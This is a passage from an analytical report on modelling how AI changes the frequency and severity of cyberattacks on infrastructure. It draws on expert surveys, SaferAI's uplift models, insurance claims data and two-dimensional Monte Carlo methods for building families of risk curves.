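Experts and superforecasters gave lower probabilities when asked directly about very large losses than the model implies. If the damage from a worm is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $1 billion and $150 billion, a little over half of the attacks in the model cost at least $10 billion. The experts' 38% chance of an attack then implies about a 21% chance of an attack that large, but they gave 12% when asked directly. For superforecasters, the implied chance is 14% and the direct answer was 5%. Some of this gap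 may come from the assumed spread of damage, and some from the months between the two waves and the loss of half the experts.

The organisers also asked about the total damage from all such worms in 2026. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, the highest being $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The organisers multiplied each probability by the damage in its range, added the results, and let respondents correct the sum if it looked wrong.

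| Expected damage in 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| AI that enables elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The estimate in the upper row is about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find it implausible and give more weight to their other estimates. Part of the excess may come from a tiny probability. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the damage were $3 trillion, that chance alone would add $3 billion to the expected damage, while a 0.02% chance would add only $600 million. Probably no one can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection.

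### From one probability to one point

The $10 billion question supplies one point on each respondent's risk curve. For one year, the Poisson formula is p = 1 − exp(−F), so

F = −ln(1 − p).

| Median answer for worms of $10 billion or more | Probability in 2026 | Events per year | Once in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no further AI progress | 12% | 0.13 | 8 years |
| Experts, with the AI capability | 41% | 0.53 | 2 years |
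| Superforecasters, no further AI progress | 5% | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Superforecasters, with the AI capability | 15% | 0.16 | 6 years |

The experts' probability rises by a factor of 3.5, but the rate rises by a factor of about four. The difference grows at higher probabilities, so an analyst who wants the frequency multiplier, k, should divide the rates, not the probabilities.

The formula assumes that events are independent, which would not hold if one attack inspired copycats. If each $10 billion worm led to one copycat of the same size in the same year, a 41% chance of at least one worm would imply an average of 1.06 a year instead of 0.53.

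The formula also gives the wrong average when respondents are unsure of the rate. For example, a respondent might think the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1.5 attacks a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 5% in the first case and 78% in the second, so the respondent would answer 41%, the average of the two. The formula converts that answer to 0.53 attacks a year, but the respondent's average rate is 0.78. Someone certain that the rate was 0.53 would also have answered 41%.

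A single point also barely constrains how often still larger losses happen. For a Pareto tail that starts at $10 billion or below, the share of worms causing losses above $10 billion that also exceed $100 billion is 10^−α. This share is 3% if α = 1.5, 10% if α = 1, and 22% if α = 0.65. At the experts' rate of 0.53 events a year, losses above $100 billion would happen about once every 60, 19 or 8 years, respectively.

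The direct answers to the two questions are hard to reconcile. If worms that cause $10 billion or more in damage account for nearly all of the expected damage, then the median expert's forecasts of $15 billion a year and 0.13 events a year, with no further AI progress, imply an average of nearly $120 billion per event. For the median superforecaster, the average is nearly $200 billion. Both exceed the roughly $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti give as the worst case for the 2017 worms. The medians may come from different people, so this does not prove that any one respondent was inconsistent, but a follow-up question about attacks above $100 billion would have helped to find out.

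To trace a whole curve, the organisers could ask each person about several loss sizes:

- How many worms a year would cost more than $100 million, and more than $1 billion? (For common events, a number works better than a probability. Chances of 99% and 99.9% look alike, but they correspond to 4.6 and 6.9 events a year.)
- What is the chance of at least one worm above $10 billion?
- If a worm costs more than $10 billion, what is the chance that it costs more than $100 billion?
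- How low and how high could each of these frequencies plausibly be?

Only the last question produces a family of curves for each respondent. The survey's question about total damage covers many loss sizes, but it gives points on the aggregate curve, not the risk curve.

### Why the median respondent is not the mean curve

Halstead and Righetti mostly report medians, which is sensible for a small survey because one extreme answer can't distort them. They also cite research showing that a group's median or average forecast is usually more accurate than an individual's. But the mean curve averages rates, so high answers affect it strongly.

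Suppose five respondents give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 12%, 40% and 80% for a $10 billion loss. The median is 12%, or 0.13 events a year. Converting all five answers to rates and averaging them gives 0.46 events a year, more than three times the median rate. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 80%, the median would stay the same, but the mean rate would rise to 0.74.

Medians at different loss sizes can also come from different people, so a curve drawn through them may not match anyone's view. In the question about total damage, the medians for the separate ranges may not add up to 100%, even though each respondent's probabilities do.

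To build a family of curves, an analyst would keep every respondent's curve and give each one a weight. Weighting the 21 people in the first wave equally would give the superforecasters 62% of the total, because more of them replied. Giving each group half would be just as easy to defend. The choice would visibly change the mean curve, because the median expert's rate under the AI condition is more than three times the median superforecaster's. The published medians and charts are not enough for this calculation, which needs the individual answers.

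### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

The commenter who asked SaferAI how attackers respond to profits and how defenders respond to losses thought experts would give better estimates if asked directly for the annual damage. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for these reactions, or for a government stepping in.

SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier. Two experts asked for a total might picture different attacks and appear to disagree about the risk when they had answered different questions. Estimating each factor separately also shows which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which helps defenders decide where to spend money.

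SaferAI had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The commenter did not count this as an advantage, because if experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. This seems right, and the worm survey may contain an example. Respondents estimated ability and willingness, but the formula and damage range that turned those answers into dollars were part of the study's design.

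SaferAI conceded that the accuracy gained by asking about the parts might be lost when the answers are multiplied together, and that it had not tested this. It would like to ask experts about both the parts and the total, and use their totals to check the model, but it had lacked the time and the money to pay them. Halstead and Righetti asked both kinds of question for a similar reason. If direct answers about the total differ systematically from the model's results, respondents may not believe the model.

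### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

Experiments give some support to decomposition, which means splitting a problem into factors and multiplying them, mostly when the answer is extreme and uncertain. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. They then ran experiments with 280 people and ten new problems, and again found an improvement when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

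Annual damage in dollars seems to fit this description. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives numbers in the millions or more as typical cases for the technique. The finding applies less clearly to a probability such as 41%, which is neither very large nor in an unfamiliar unit.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Suppose a model has ten factors, each typically wrong by about 10%. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the result is typically wrong by about 35%. If every factor is 10% too high, the result is 2.6 times too high. An expert who overrates AI in general could easily overestimate every factor. Halstead and Righetti kept their model small partly for this reason.

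*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997) reports experiments in which programming students estimated how long they would take to finish software projects, both as a whole and task by task. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their estimates, where very few should have been. Splitting the projects into tasks made no difference to this overconfidence. This is discouraging for a family of risk curves, because the spread between the curves depends on people knowing how wrong they might be.

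*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial test of the commenter's point about attackers' motives. The researchers asked 96 people in Spain to forecast three decisions by other people, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated May's chance of winning and the lowest chance of winning at which she would call an election. Decomposition can therefore account for the decision-maker's incentives by including them in the narrow questions.

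Gomez and colleagues tried four rules for combining the two estimates. The strictest rule predicts with certainty that people will act whenever their chance of success is above their minimum, and it did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three make less certain predictions and did better on average, but they made the best forecasters less accurate, and about half of the combined forecasts scored worse than an answer of 50% would have. All 288 forecasts concerned only three events.

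Some of the improvement came from pulling overconfident answers towards 50%, which would make estimates for rare catastrophes worse. One of the three successful rules sets the probability at e^c/(e^c + e^b), where c is the estimated chance of success and b is the minimum chance the decision-maker would accept. Because c and b both lie between 0 and 1, the rule always gives at least about 27%, even for an attack that is certain to fail. The median superforecaster put the chance of a trillion-dollar year at 0.1%, far below the lowest probability this rule can give.

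## Does AI make attacks more frequent or more damaging?

AI can raise a risk curve by making damaging attacks more frequent or more costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records concern about both. The evidence so far points more towards frequency, but most of it concerns ransomware, not attacks on power, fuel or water. The difference matters because doubling the number of events raises the average annual loss as much as doubling the cost of each event, but the two have different effects on how often very large losses occur.

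### How k and s move the curve

The frequency multiplier, k, is the factor by which AI multiplies the event rate, λ. It multiplies F(x) by k at every loss size, so the whole curve moves up. The severity multiplier, s, is the factor by which AI multiplies the loss from each event, which moves the curve to the right. With s = 2, an attack that would have cost $500 million costs $1 billion. To find how many events now exceed x, an analyst counts the events that would have exceeded x/s before, then multiplies by k:

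new F(x) = k × F(x/s).

In a Pareto tail, F(x/s) equals s^α × F(x), so the two multipliers together multiply the tail by k × s^α. The table shows the result for the running example of two events a year, a $10 million minimum and α = 1.5.

| (Illustration) | Baseline | Frequency doubles (k = 2) | Severity doubles (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above $100 million | 0.063 per year | 0.126 | 0.179 |
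| Losses above $1 billion | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0057 |
| Losses above $10 billion | 0.00006 | 0.00013 | 0.00018 |
| Mean annual loss | $60 million | $120 million | $120 million |

Doubling severity multiplies the frequency of losses above $1 billion by 2^1.5, or 2.8. The mean annual loss is the same in the last two columns because doubling the frequency adds more of the smallest events. The two curves cross at about $16 million.

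This ranking depends on α. When α = 1, doubling either frequency or severity doubles the tail. When α = 0.65, in the middle of the published range for cyber losses, doubling frequency still doubles the tail, but doubling severity raises it by a factor of only 1.6. An analyst who accepts that range should therefore worry more about a doubling in the number of attacks than in their severity.

It can also be hard to tell k from s in the records. The table uses the same two events a year. If every attack costs twice as much, attacks that used to cost $5–10 million now pass the $10 million minimum. If the Pareto shape continues down to $5 million, there are now 5.7 events a year above the minimum, and their average cost is still $30 million. Someone with records only of losses above $10 million would see almost three times as many events with the same average cost, and would naturally conclude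 that attacks had become more frequent, even though only the cost of each attack had changed.

### Volume, efficacy and damage

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits the effect on frequency into two ratios. Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number at baseline. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. If the two are independent, the frequency multiplier k is their product. Suppose AI increases the number of groups from 10 to 12, each group's attempts from four a year to five, and the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 8%. Volume uplift is 60/40 = 1.5 and efficacy uplift is 8/5 = 1.6, so k = 2.4 and the event rate rises from 2 to 4.8 a year.

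SaferAI's simulated experts gave most likely values for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which imply these rough multipliers:

| Ransomware against smaller firms | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Volume uplift | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Efficacy uplift | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Frequency multiplier, k | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Severity multiplier, s (recovery cost only) | 1.08 | 1.17 |

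Almost all of the extra harm comes from frequency. The human experts who discussed the same scenario disagreed about whether AI would make each attack more costly. Some argued that attackers who get further into a network leave more to repair, or that AI could help them find more valuable data. Others replied that small firms rarely divide their networks, so an attacker with high privileges can already reach most of the network. Ransoms also depend on what a victim can afford, and a larger demand may put the company out of business. This argument is weaker for attacks on a power utility, because much of the loss falls on its customers.

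SaferAI compares the factors in all nine scenarios using Shapley values, which divide a total change among its causes by switching the causes on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. It applies them to the logarithm of harm. Because the factors multiply, each factor's contribution depends only on the logarithm of its own increase. With the most likely values for ransomware and the AI of October 2025, the chance of success accounts for roughly 60% of the rise in log harm, the number of attackers for 20%, and attempts per attacker and damage for 10% each. SaferAI's own shares may differ because they use means rather than most likely values.

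The same factor can account for most of the rise in one of the nine scenarios and reduce the harm in another, although some of the reductions probably come from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest cause of change. The simulated experts often explained this by the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. The attack steps that matter most are getting in, running malicious code, gaining privileges, moving between machines and doing the final damage.

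These shares describe average annual harm, so doubling the damage per attack counts the same as doubling the number of attacks. For the frequency of very large losses, the logarithm of the damage multiplier has to be multiplied by α. If α were 1.5, damage's share in the ransomware example would rise from about 10% to 14%.

### Limits on success and attempts

A probability of success can't exceed 100%, so a baseline of 5% can rise at most twentyfold. Individual steps reach the limit sooner. In the illustration, three steps each have a 50% chance of success and the fourth has a 40% chance. Multiplying each by 1.5 raises the overall chance from 5% to about 25%. The same increase can't be applied again, because the three steps now at 75% would exceed 100%.

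Analysts can avoid this by multiplying the odds instead. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 1, or 75%, and tripling them again gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If AI triples the odds of all four steps, the overall chance rises from 5% to 28%, and a second tripling raises it to 62%. The first tripling multiplies the event rate by 5.6 and the second by only 2.2.

The average chance of success also depends on whom AI helps. One argument in SaferAI's workshop was that AI would help weaker ransomware groups more than strong ones, which already have the skills. But a few groups may make most of the attacks. According to the workshop summary, eight sellers of stolen network access account for 80% of all listings. Suppose strong groups make 80% of attempts and succeed 10% of the time, while weak groups make the rest and succeed 2% of the time. If AI brings the weak groups up to 10%,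 their success rate rises fivefold, but the average rises only from 8.4% to 10%.

Estimates of success with AI can differ greatly even within one paper. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two figures for the chance that an attacker completes every step needed to take over an organisation's network domain. Evidence about complete attacks by AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview gives 60%, while multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives 8.4%. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question and uses the 60% figure in its main results. With the illustration's 5% baseline, efficacy uplift would be 12 using the 60% figure and 1.7 using the 8.4% figure. Part of the gap may come from tests on networks that are easier to attack than real ones.

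The number of attempts depends partly on cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rodriguez and colleagues looked for attack steps that AI could make cheaper. They examined seven typical kinds of attack and built a benchmark of 50 challenges based on them. They identified potential savings but did not measure what attackers have saved.

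When AI makes one step of an attack cheaper, the total saving is limited by that step's share of the attack's cost. Suppose a step accounts for 40% of the cost and AI makes it 75% cheaper. The whole attack then costs 30% less, so an attacker with the same budget could make 43% more attempts. Even if AI made the step free, the attacker could make only 67% more attempts, because the other steps would still cost the same.

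AI could save attackers much more time when it does most of the work. Jackson and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. If those operations would otherwise have taken the same share of the team's time, and time was the only limit, the team could run five to ten times as many attacks. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated a much smaller increase in ransomware attempts per group, of 8% with the AI of October 2025 and 25% with the more capable system. According to their responses, faster technical work would probably not overcome the other limits, and people still have to check what the AI produces.

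For state attacks on infrastructure, the main limit may be political. According to Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, better AI will significantly raise the rate of attacks if three conditions hold:

- It helps with every step that limits the rate.
- More attacks would not set off a strong reaction, such as retaliation.
- It does not help defenders as much.

The second condition looks doubtful for attacks on power grids. The attackers in SaferAI's scenarios want to avoid full retaliation, so they would not necessarily attack sooner or more often if attacks became cheaper.

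### When AI changes the mix of events

SaferAI's results suggest that AI increases the numbers of small and large events by different proportions, which a single k cannot represent. SaferAI has no simple formula for "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Instead, it compares the number of attackers and successful attacks for small and large targets.

SaferAI found no clear target uplift for ransomware. The simulated experts expected more groups to attack small firms but hardly any more to attack large ones, and estimated successful attacks also rose much more against small firms. Its mixed results for power utilities, described earlier, may mean that more attackers go after large utilities without succeeding much more often. SaferAI concludes that target uplift needs more direct modelling.

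The next table shows how such shifts could change a risk curve. It splits the illustration's two events a year between small and large utilities, on the assumption that 1% of events at large utilities cost more than $1 billion and none at small ones do. In the middle column, AI triples successful attacks on small utilities and raises those on large ones by half. The last column swaps these two increases.

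| (Illustration) | Baseline | AI helps mostly against small utilities | AI helps mostly against large utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events at small utilities, average loss $20 million | 1.8 per year | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Events at large utilities, average loss $120 million | 0.2 per year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average loss per event | $30 million | $25 million | $38 million |
| Mean annual loss | $60 million | $144 million | $126 million |
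| Losses above $1 billion | 0.002 per year | 0.003 | 0.006 |

In the middle column, the average event costs less than before, but total harm more than doubles. Many new attacks by less skilled people could produce this pattern. The total number of events rises from 2 to 5.7 a year, so k is 2.85. Multiplying the whole curve by k would predict 0.0057 losses above $1 billion a year, almost twice the true figure. In the last column, the same method would predict 0.0033 a year, a little over half the true figure. The mean annual loss is also misleading here, because it is higher in the middle column even though billion-dollar losses are twice as frequent in the last one.

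AI could also change the tail index, α. Suppose it adds nothing to the damage from a $10 million attack, 26% to a $100 million attack and 58% to a $1 billion attack, with the same pattern for larger losses. AI might add more to large attacks because they need more coordination, such as opening breakers at 30 substations at once. α would then fall from 1.5 to about 1.36. There would still be two events a year, but losses above $1 billion would become almost twice as frequent and losses above $10 billion 2.6 times as frequent.

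If AI instead adds many small attacks that cost just over $10 million each and leaves the large ones unchanged, a Pareto curve fitted to all the events will have a higher α. The average loss per event would fall, which would look reassuring, but large losses would be just as frequent as before.

### What insurance claims show

In *Cyber insurance* (2026), Munich Re's experts expect AI agents to affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. This agrees with SaferAI's ransomware estimates, but it is the experts' judgement, not a finding from the claims insurers receive after real attacks. Publicly reported ransomware attacks increased by nearly 50% in 2025, according to The Star's *Munich Re*, a news story about the same report.

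The insurer Chubb publishes both the number of claims per 100 policies and the average cost of a claim. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives these trends for Europe and the UK:

| Company's annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | Up 86% from 2024 to 2025 | $82,621 in 2025, a five-year high |
| $100–999 million | 1.51 in 2025, a five-year low | $318,820 in 2025, up 210% over five years |
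| $1 billion or more | Down about 68% from 2020 to 2025 | Up about 100% from 2024 to 2025 |

Claims became more costly for companies of every size, but more frequent only for the smallest in the latest year. The revenue boundaries between the size groups are uncertain, because Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives what appear to be the same figures with much lower boundaries.

Measures of frequency differ partly because they count different things. According to industry data cited in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), reported cyber insurance claims rose by about 40% in 2024. A total like this can rise simply because more companies buy insurance. Chubb's figures avoid this problem because they are calculated per 100 policies. Criminals often publish the names of ransomware victims who refuse to pay, so counts of publicly reported ransomware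 can rise when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Many cyber claims don't involve an attacker. Chubb describes a company that paid about $6.5 million to settle thousands of demands alleging that its website's tracking pixels shared visitors' data without their consent. Munich Re's claims include about one non-malicious loss for every three malicious ones. Chubb attributes part of the rise in US claim costs to lawsuits over privacy and data breaches. Lawsuits explain much less of the rise in Europe, where Chubb points to broader, more complex breaches and higher regulatory costs for large companies.

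Changes in insurance terms can also look like changes in attacks. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays. When deductibles rise, small claims disappear, so claims become less frequent and their average cost goes up. In the illustration, counting only losses above $20 million instead of $10 million cuts the event rate by 65% and doubles the average loss. Chubb's figures for large companies also show fewer claims and a higher average cost, though over different periods, so the higher average alone is not good evidence that attacks have become more damaging.

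Ransomware recovery costs vary so much from year to year that a small effect of AI would be hard to detect. Surveys by the security company Sophos, which SaferAI used for its baseline, put the average at $1.82 million in 2023, about $2.8 million in 2024 and $1.53 million in 2025. SaferAI's values imply that the AI of October 2025 raises recovery costs by 8%, which is much smaller than either of these year-to-year changes.

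Even perfect claims data would not isolate k, because the change in frequency from one year to the next is k multiplied by the effect of everything else that changed. If claims fall by 20%, AI might have doubled the attacks (k = 2) while better security stopped 60% of them, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Or AI might have helped defenders slightly (k = 0.8) while nothing else changed. Labelling each claim by whether the attacker used AI would help, but some of the attacks that used AI would have succeeded without it.

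Averages also obscure the rare attacks that cause very large losses. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), according to Chubb. That is more than 1,000 times the average claim by a large company in Europe and the UK, though the comparison is rough because a claim covers only the insured company's losses. An analyst can still learn more about the high-loss end of a risk curve from one such event than from thousands of ordinary claims.

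### When defenders use AI too

Uplift measures only what attackers gain from AI. The multipliers k and s also include what defenders gain, so they can be less than 1. In the illustration, suppose AI doubles the number of attempts, but AI-based monitoring halves both the chance of gaining administrator rights and the chance of reaching the control equipment. Then k = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If AI also helps operators restore the supply sooner, cutting the cost of each event by 30%, then s = 0.7. Losses above $1 billion become about 70% less frequent, falling from once in 500 years to once in about 1,700.

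The insurers' evidence that AI reduces claims is weak. Chubb credits AI with part of the fall in claims because it helps detect attacks, but does not compare customers who use these tools with customers who don't. Chubb also offers its policyholders security services, including threat detection, so it has some commercial interest in this explanation. In the United States, claims became much less frequent for companies of all sizes between 2020 and 2022, which Chubb attributes to better security and resilience. Most of that fall came before the current generation of AI tools, so a similar fall today need not be due to AI.

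Better detection may also prevent only part of a loss. In one case Chubb describes, a detection tool largely stopped criminals from encrypting a company's computers. The criminals still stole the health information and Social Security numbers of more than four million people, and the claim cost $4.7 million. A pipeline operator could have a similar problem if it detects an intruder in time to protect its control equipment but shuts down the pipeline as a precaution.

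Defensive AI may help large organisations more than small ones. Experts in SaferAI's workshop thought strong detection could stop ransomware at the last step, but that most small firms lack it. This could help explain why Chubb's claims became more frequent among small companies and less frequent among large ones. But criminals also move to easier victims when large companies improve their security by other means, so the pattern doesn't show that AI is the cause.

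Small utilities may have the same disadvantage. SaferAI describes its smaller power utility as "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality". Suppose AI doubles the number of successful attacks on small utilities in the illustration, while better defences halve the number on large ones. The event rate then rises from 2 to 3.7 a year and the mean annual loss rises from $60 million to $84 million, but losses above $1 billion become half as frequent.

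## How does uncertainty about AI's effect become a family of curves?

The evidence leaves a wide range of possible values for k and s. An analyst can turn this uncertainty into a family of curves by running one simulation inside another, a method called two-dimensional Monte Carlo. (Monte Carlo methods estimate a result from many random draws.) The outer loop draws a possible value for each uncertain quantity, and the inner loop calculates the risk curve those values imply, so each pass through the outer loop produces one curve.

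### The two loops, step by step

Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, in *The mc2d package*, set out the method in a manual for software they built for food safety. They call aleatory uncertainty "variability" and epistemic uncertainty simply "uncertainty". For the running illustration, the steps are:

1. Sort the inputs. The $10 million minimum is fixed by definition. The number of attacks in a given year and the cost of each one are matters of chance. The number of attempts per year, their chance of success, α, k and s are unknown.
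2. Draw one value for each unknown input. Attempts times the chance of success gives the baseline event rate, λ.
3. Hold those values fixed and simulate many years. For each year, draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution with rate kλ. Draw a baseline loss for each event from the Pareto distribution, and multiply it by s.
4. Count the losses above each amount and divide by the number of simulated years. This gives one curve.
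5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

The number of events belongs to both layers, because it varies by chance around an unknown rate. Pouillot and colleagues handle such inputs hierarchically, drawing the rate in the outer loop and the count in the inner loop. If the outer loop draws the chance of success *with* AI, k should leave out AI's effect on that chance so that it isn't counted twice.

The illustration is simple enough that a formula can replace steps 3 and 4:

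F(x) = k × λ × (x / (s × $10 million))^−α.

If a pass draws 40 attempts, a 5% chance of success, α = 1.5, k = 3 and s = 1, then F($1 billion) = 3 × (40 × 0.05)/1,000 = 0.006 per year. Some models, such as those with insurance policy terms, have no such formula and need the simulated years.

A formula also avoids the random error that simulation adds. If the true frequency is 0.002 per year, 1,000 simulated years contain two such losses on average, and 14% of passes contain none. The curves would differ by chance even if every pass used the same inputs, and a reader could mistake this noise for uncertainty about AI's effect. Reducing the error to about 10% takes 50,000 simulated years per pass. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises analysts to run more simulations than they think necessary and to check that the high end of the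 results stays stable.

The outer loop has sampling error too. In 100 random passes, a possibility with a 20% weight comes up 20 times, give or take 4. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this error by dividing each distribution into slices of equal probability and drawing from every slice. The EPA generally recommends this method for complex models.

Pouillot and colleagues demonstrate the two loops with invented data on young children who eat contaminated ground beef. Setting every unknown to a single value gives an average risk of illness of about 5%, but doesn't show how uncertain that figure is. They then treat two inputs as unknown: the concentration of bacteria and the chance that a single bacterium causes illness. With 101 outer passes of 1,001 simulated servings each, the best estimate is 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 7.9%.

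SaferAI's cyber models have only the outer loop. Murray and colleagues left out the two-loop version to keep their first models simple, but list it as a possible extension.

### Three views of AI

Suppose the analysts know that λ = 2 and α = 1.5, and disagree only about AI's effect. The table shows three views and their weights, all invented for illustration.

| View of AI (illustration) | Weight | k | s | Losses above $100 million | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
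|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No net effect | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.063 per year | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| Moderate | 40% | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.00019 |
| Severe | 20% | 10 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.0051 |
| Mean curve | | | | 1.1 | 0.035 | 0.0011 |

On the severe view, the tail rises by a factor of 10 × 4^1.5 = 80. Billion-dollar losses then happen about once in six years, instead of once in 500 years if AI has no net effect. The severe view also implies five attacks a year above $100 million. These would be hard to miss if they were already happening, so the view makes sense only as a claim about what AI will soon do.

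The median frequency at $1 billion is 0.006 per year, or once in about 170 years. The mean is 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.006 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.035 per year, or once in about 28 years. The severe view accounts for 91% of that mean, which doesn't match the frequency in any of the three views.

As with the survey answers about worms, only the mean depends on how bad the worst possibilities are. If the severe view's value of k doubles to 20, the mean rises to 0.067 but the median stays at 0.006.

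The mean is the right figure for the expected number of losses, and so for the average cost. The median is right for a claim such as "the frequency is as likely to be above this as below it". Someone who quotes a single figure should say whether it is the mean or the median, since here the two differ by a factor of six.

A full analysis would also draw λ and α. Suppose the analysts put a 10% weight on α = 1, whichever view of AI is right. This gives six curves, and the mean frequency rises from 0.035 to 0.051 at $1 billion and from 0.0011 to 0.0029 at $10 billion. The curves with the lower α account for two thirds of the mean at $10 billion, despite their 10% weight.

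### What goes wrong with a single loop

Drawing everything in one loop saves work but gives only the mean curve, as with the year loss table earlier. In such a loop, the analyst picks a view of AI's effect for each simulated year and then draws that year's attacks.

The 1-in-100-year loss, meaning the loss that events exceed 0.01 times a year, is $340 million if AI has no net effect, $710 million on the moderate view and $6.3 billion on the severe view. The single loop hides this spread by giving one figure, $2.3 billion, which is wrong on every view. An insurer that held $2.3 billion in reserve would have more than three times what it needed if the no-effect or moderate view were right, and well under half if the severe view were right.

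Oracle's *Interpreting 2D Simulation Results*, part of a software manual, makes a similar comparison. In its example, the two-loop run produces 100 different values for the 95th percentile, one for each outer pass, while a run that mixes the two layers produces a single distribution and so only one value.

Labelling each simulated year, as described earlier, would recover the family of curves if there were only three views. It doesn't work when k and s can take any value in a range, because each year then has its own k and s, and a single year contains far too few attacks to trace a curve.

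Some analyses leave out either natural variability or uncertainty about parameters. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis Concepts and Terms* (2000), a chapter of its flood study, describes a US Army Corps of Engineers manual that explained risk analysis using only uncertainty about parameters. The other Corps programmes in the same manual included only natural variability. Both approaches could be called risk analysis, though their results measured different things.

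### Ten years instead of one

A mean rate is nearly enough to estimate the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss in a single year. The mean rate gives 3.5%, while calculating the chance separately for each view and averaging the results gives 3.3%. Over ten years, the two methods give very different answers.

| Losses above $1 billion in ten years (illustration) | Three views kept separate | Mean rate treated as known |
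|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chance of at least one | 19% | 30% |
| Chance of two or more | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Chance of three or more | 4.3% | 0.6% |

As with the two curves in the first example, using the mean rate overstates the chance of at least one loss in a decade and understates the chance of several. The effect is much larger here, with the chance of three or more losses understated by a factor of nearly eight. The chance of at least one loss in the decade is 80% if the severe view is right, but only about 4% if it is wrong.

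Flood studies have the same problem. The National Research Council warns that estimates of flood damage can depend on whether analysts average the two kinds of uncertainty together or separately, because the calculations are not linear. Here the non-linear step is the Poisson formula. Raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.16 multiplies it by 80, but multiplies the ten-year chance of a loss by only 40.

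The 19% comes from keeping one view of AI for the whole decade, which is a strong assumption about a technology that changes every few months. The chance would be 24% if the program drew a new view every five years, and 28% if it drew one every year. Neither is very realistic, because AI that makes attacks much easier this year will probably still do so next year. It would be better to draw a whole path for k and s in the outer loop, with each year's value depending on the one before.

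### When unknown inputs move together

So far each pass has used one value of k for all attacks. A larger model would have separate scenarios for electricity, oil, gas and water, each with its own k and s. These values should be drawn jointly, because much of the uncertainty about them has the same source. If AI systems turn out to be very good at finding flaws in remote-access software, attacks on all four become easier.

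Suppose each of the four scenarios supplies a quarter of the baseline frequency at $1 billion, or 0.0005 per year. The next table compares drawing one view of AI for all four scenarios with drawing a separate view for each.

| Total frequency at $1 billion (illustration) | One shared draw | Four separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.035 per year | 0.035 |
| Median | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| Probability that it exceeds 0.01 | 20% | 59% |
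| Probability that it exceeds 0.1 | 20% | 3% |

Making a separate draw for each of the four scenarios leaves the mean unchanged but distorts the distribution. The median rises sevenfold because at least one scenario usually turns out severe, while the worst possibility, that all four are severe, almost disappears. An analyst would then report a 3% probability, instead of 20%, that billion-dollar losses happen more than once in ten years.

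When factors multiply, dependence between them also changes the mean of their product. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of tripling the number of attempts and a 50% chance of tripling the chance of success, and otherwise has no effect on either. If the two effects are independent, the mean of k is 4. If they always occur together, it is 5, and if exactly one always occurs, it is 3. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't include this kind of dependence, although more people would probably attack if success became more likely.

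The dependence is often a guess. When data are lacking, the EPA recommends trying a range of assumptions and reporting how much the results change. It considers this especially important for the high end of a distribution, which matters most here. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to include dependence between inputs. If the analyst knows the shared cause, the model can draw that first, then draw the other inputs given its value. For example, the outer loop might draw the capability of the best AI system available to attackers, then draw k for electricity, oil, gas and water given that capability. If the cause is unclear, the analyst can link the inputs with a copula, a function that makes high values tend to occur together without changing the distribution of any single input.

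The software may not produce the dependence specified, so its output is worth checking. Pouillot and colleagues specify a rank correlation of 0.5 between two inputs in their package and get about 0.4, because one of the inputs has only three possible values. The three views of AI would cause the same problem.
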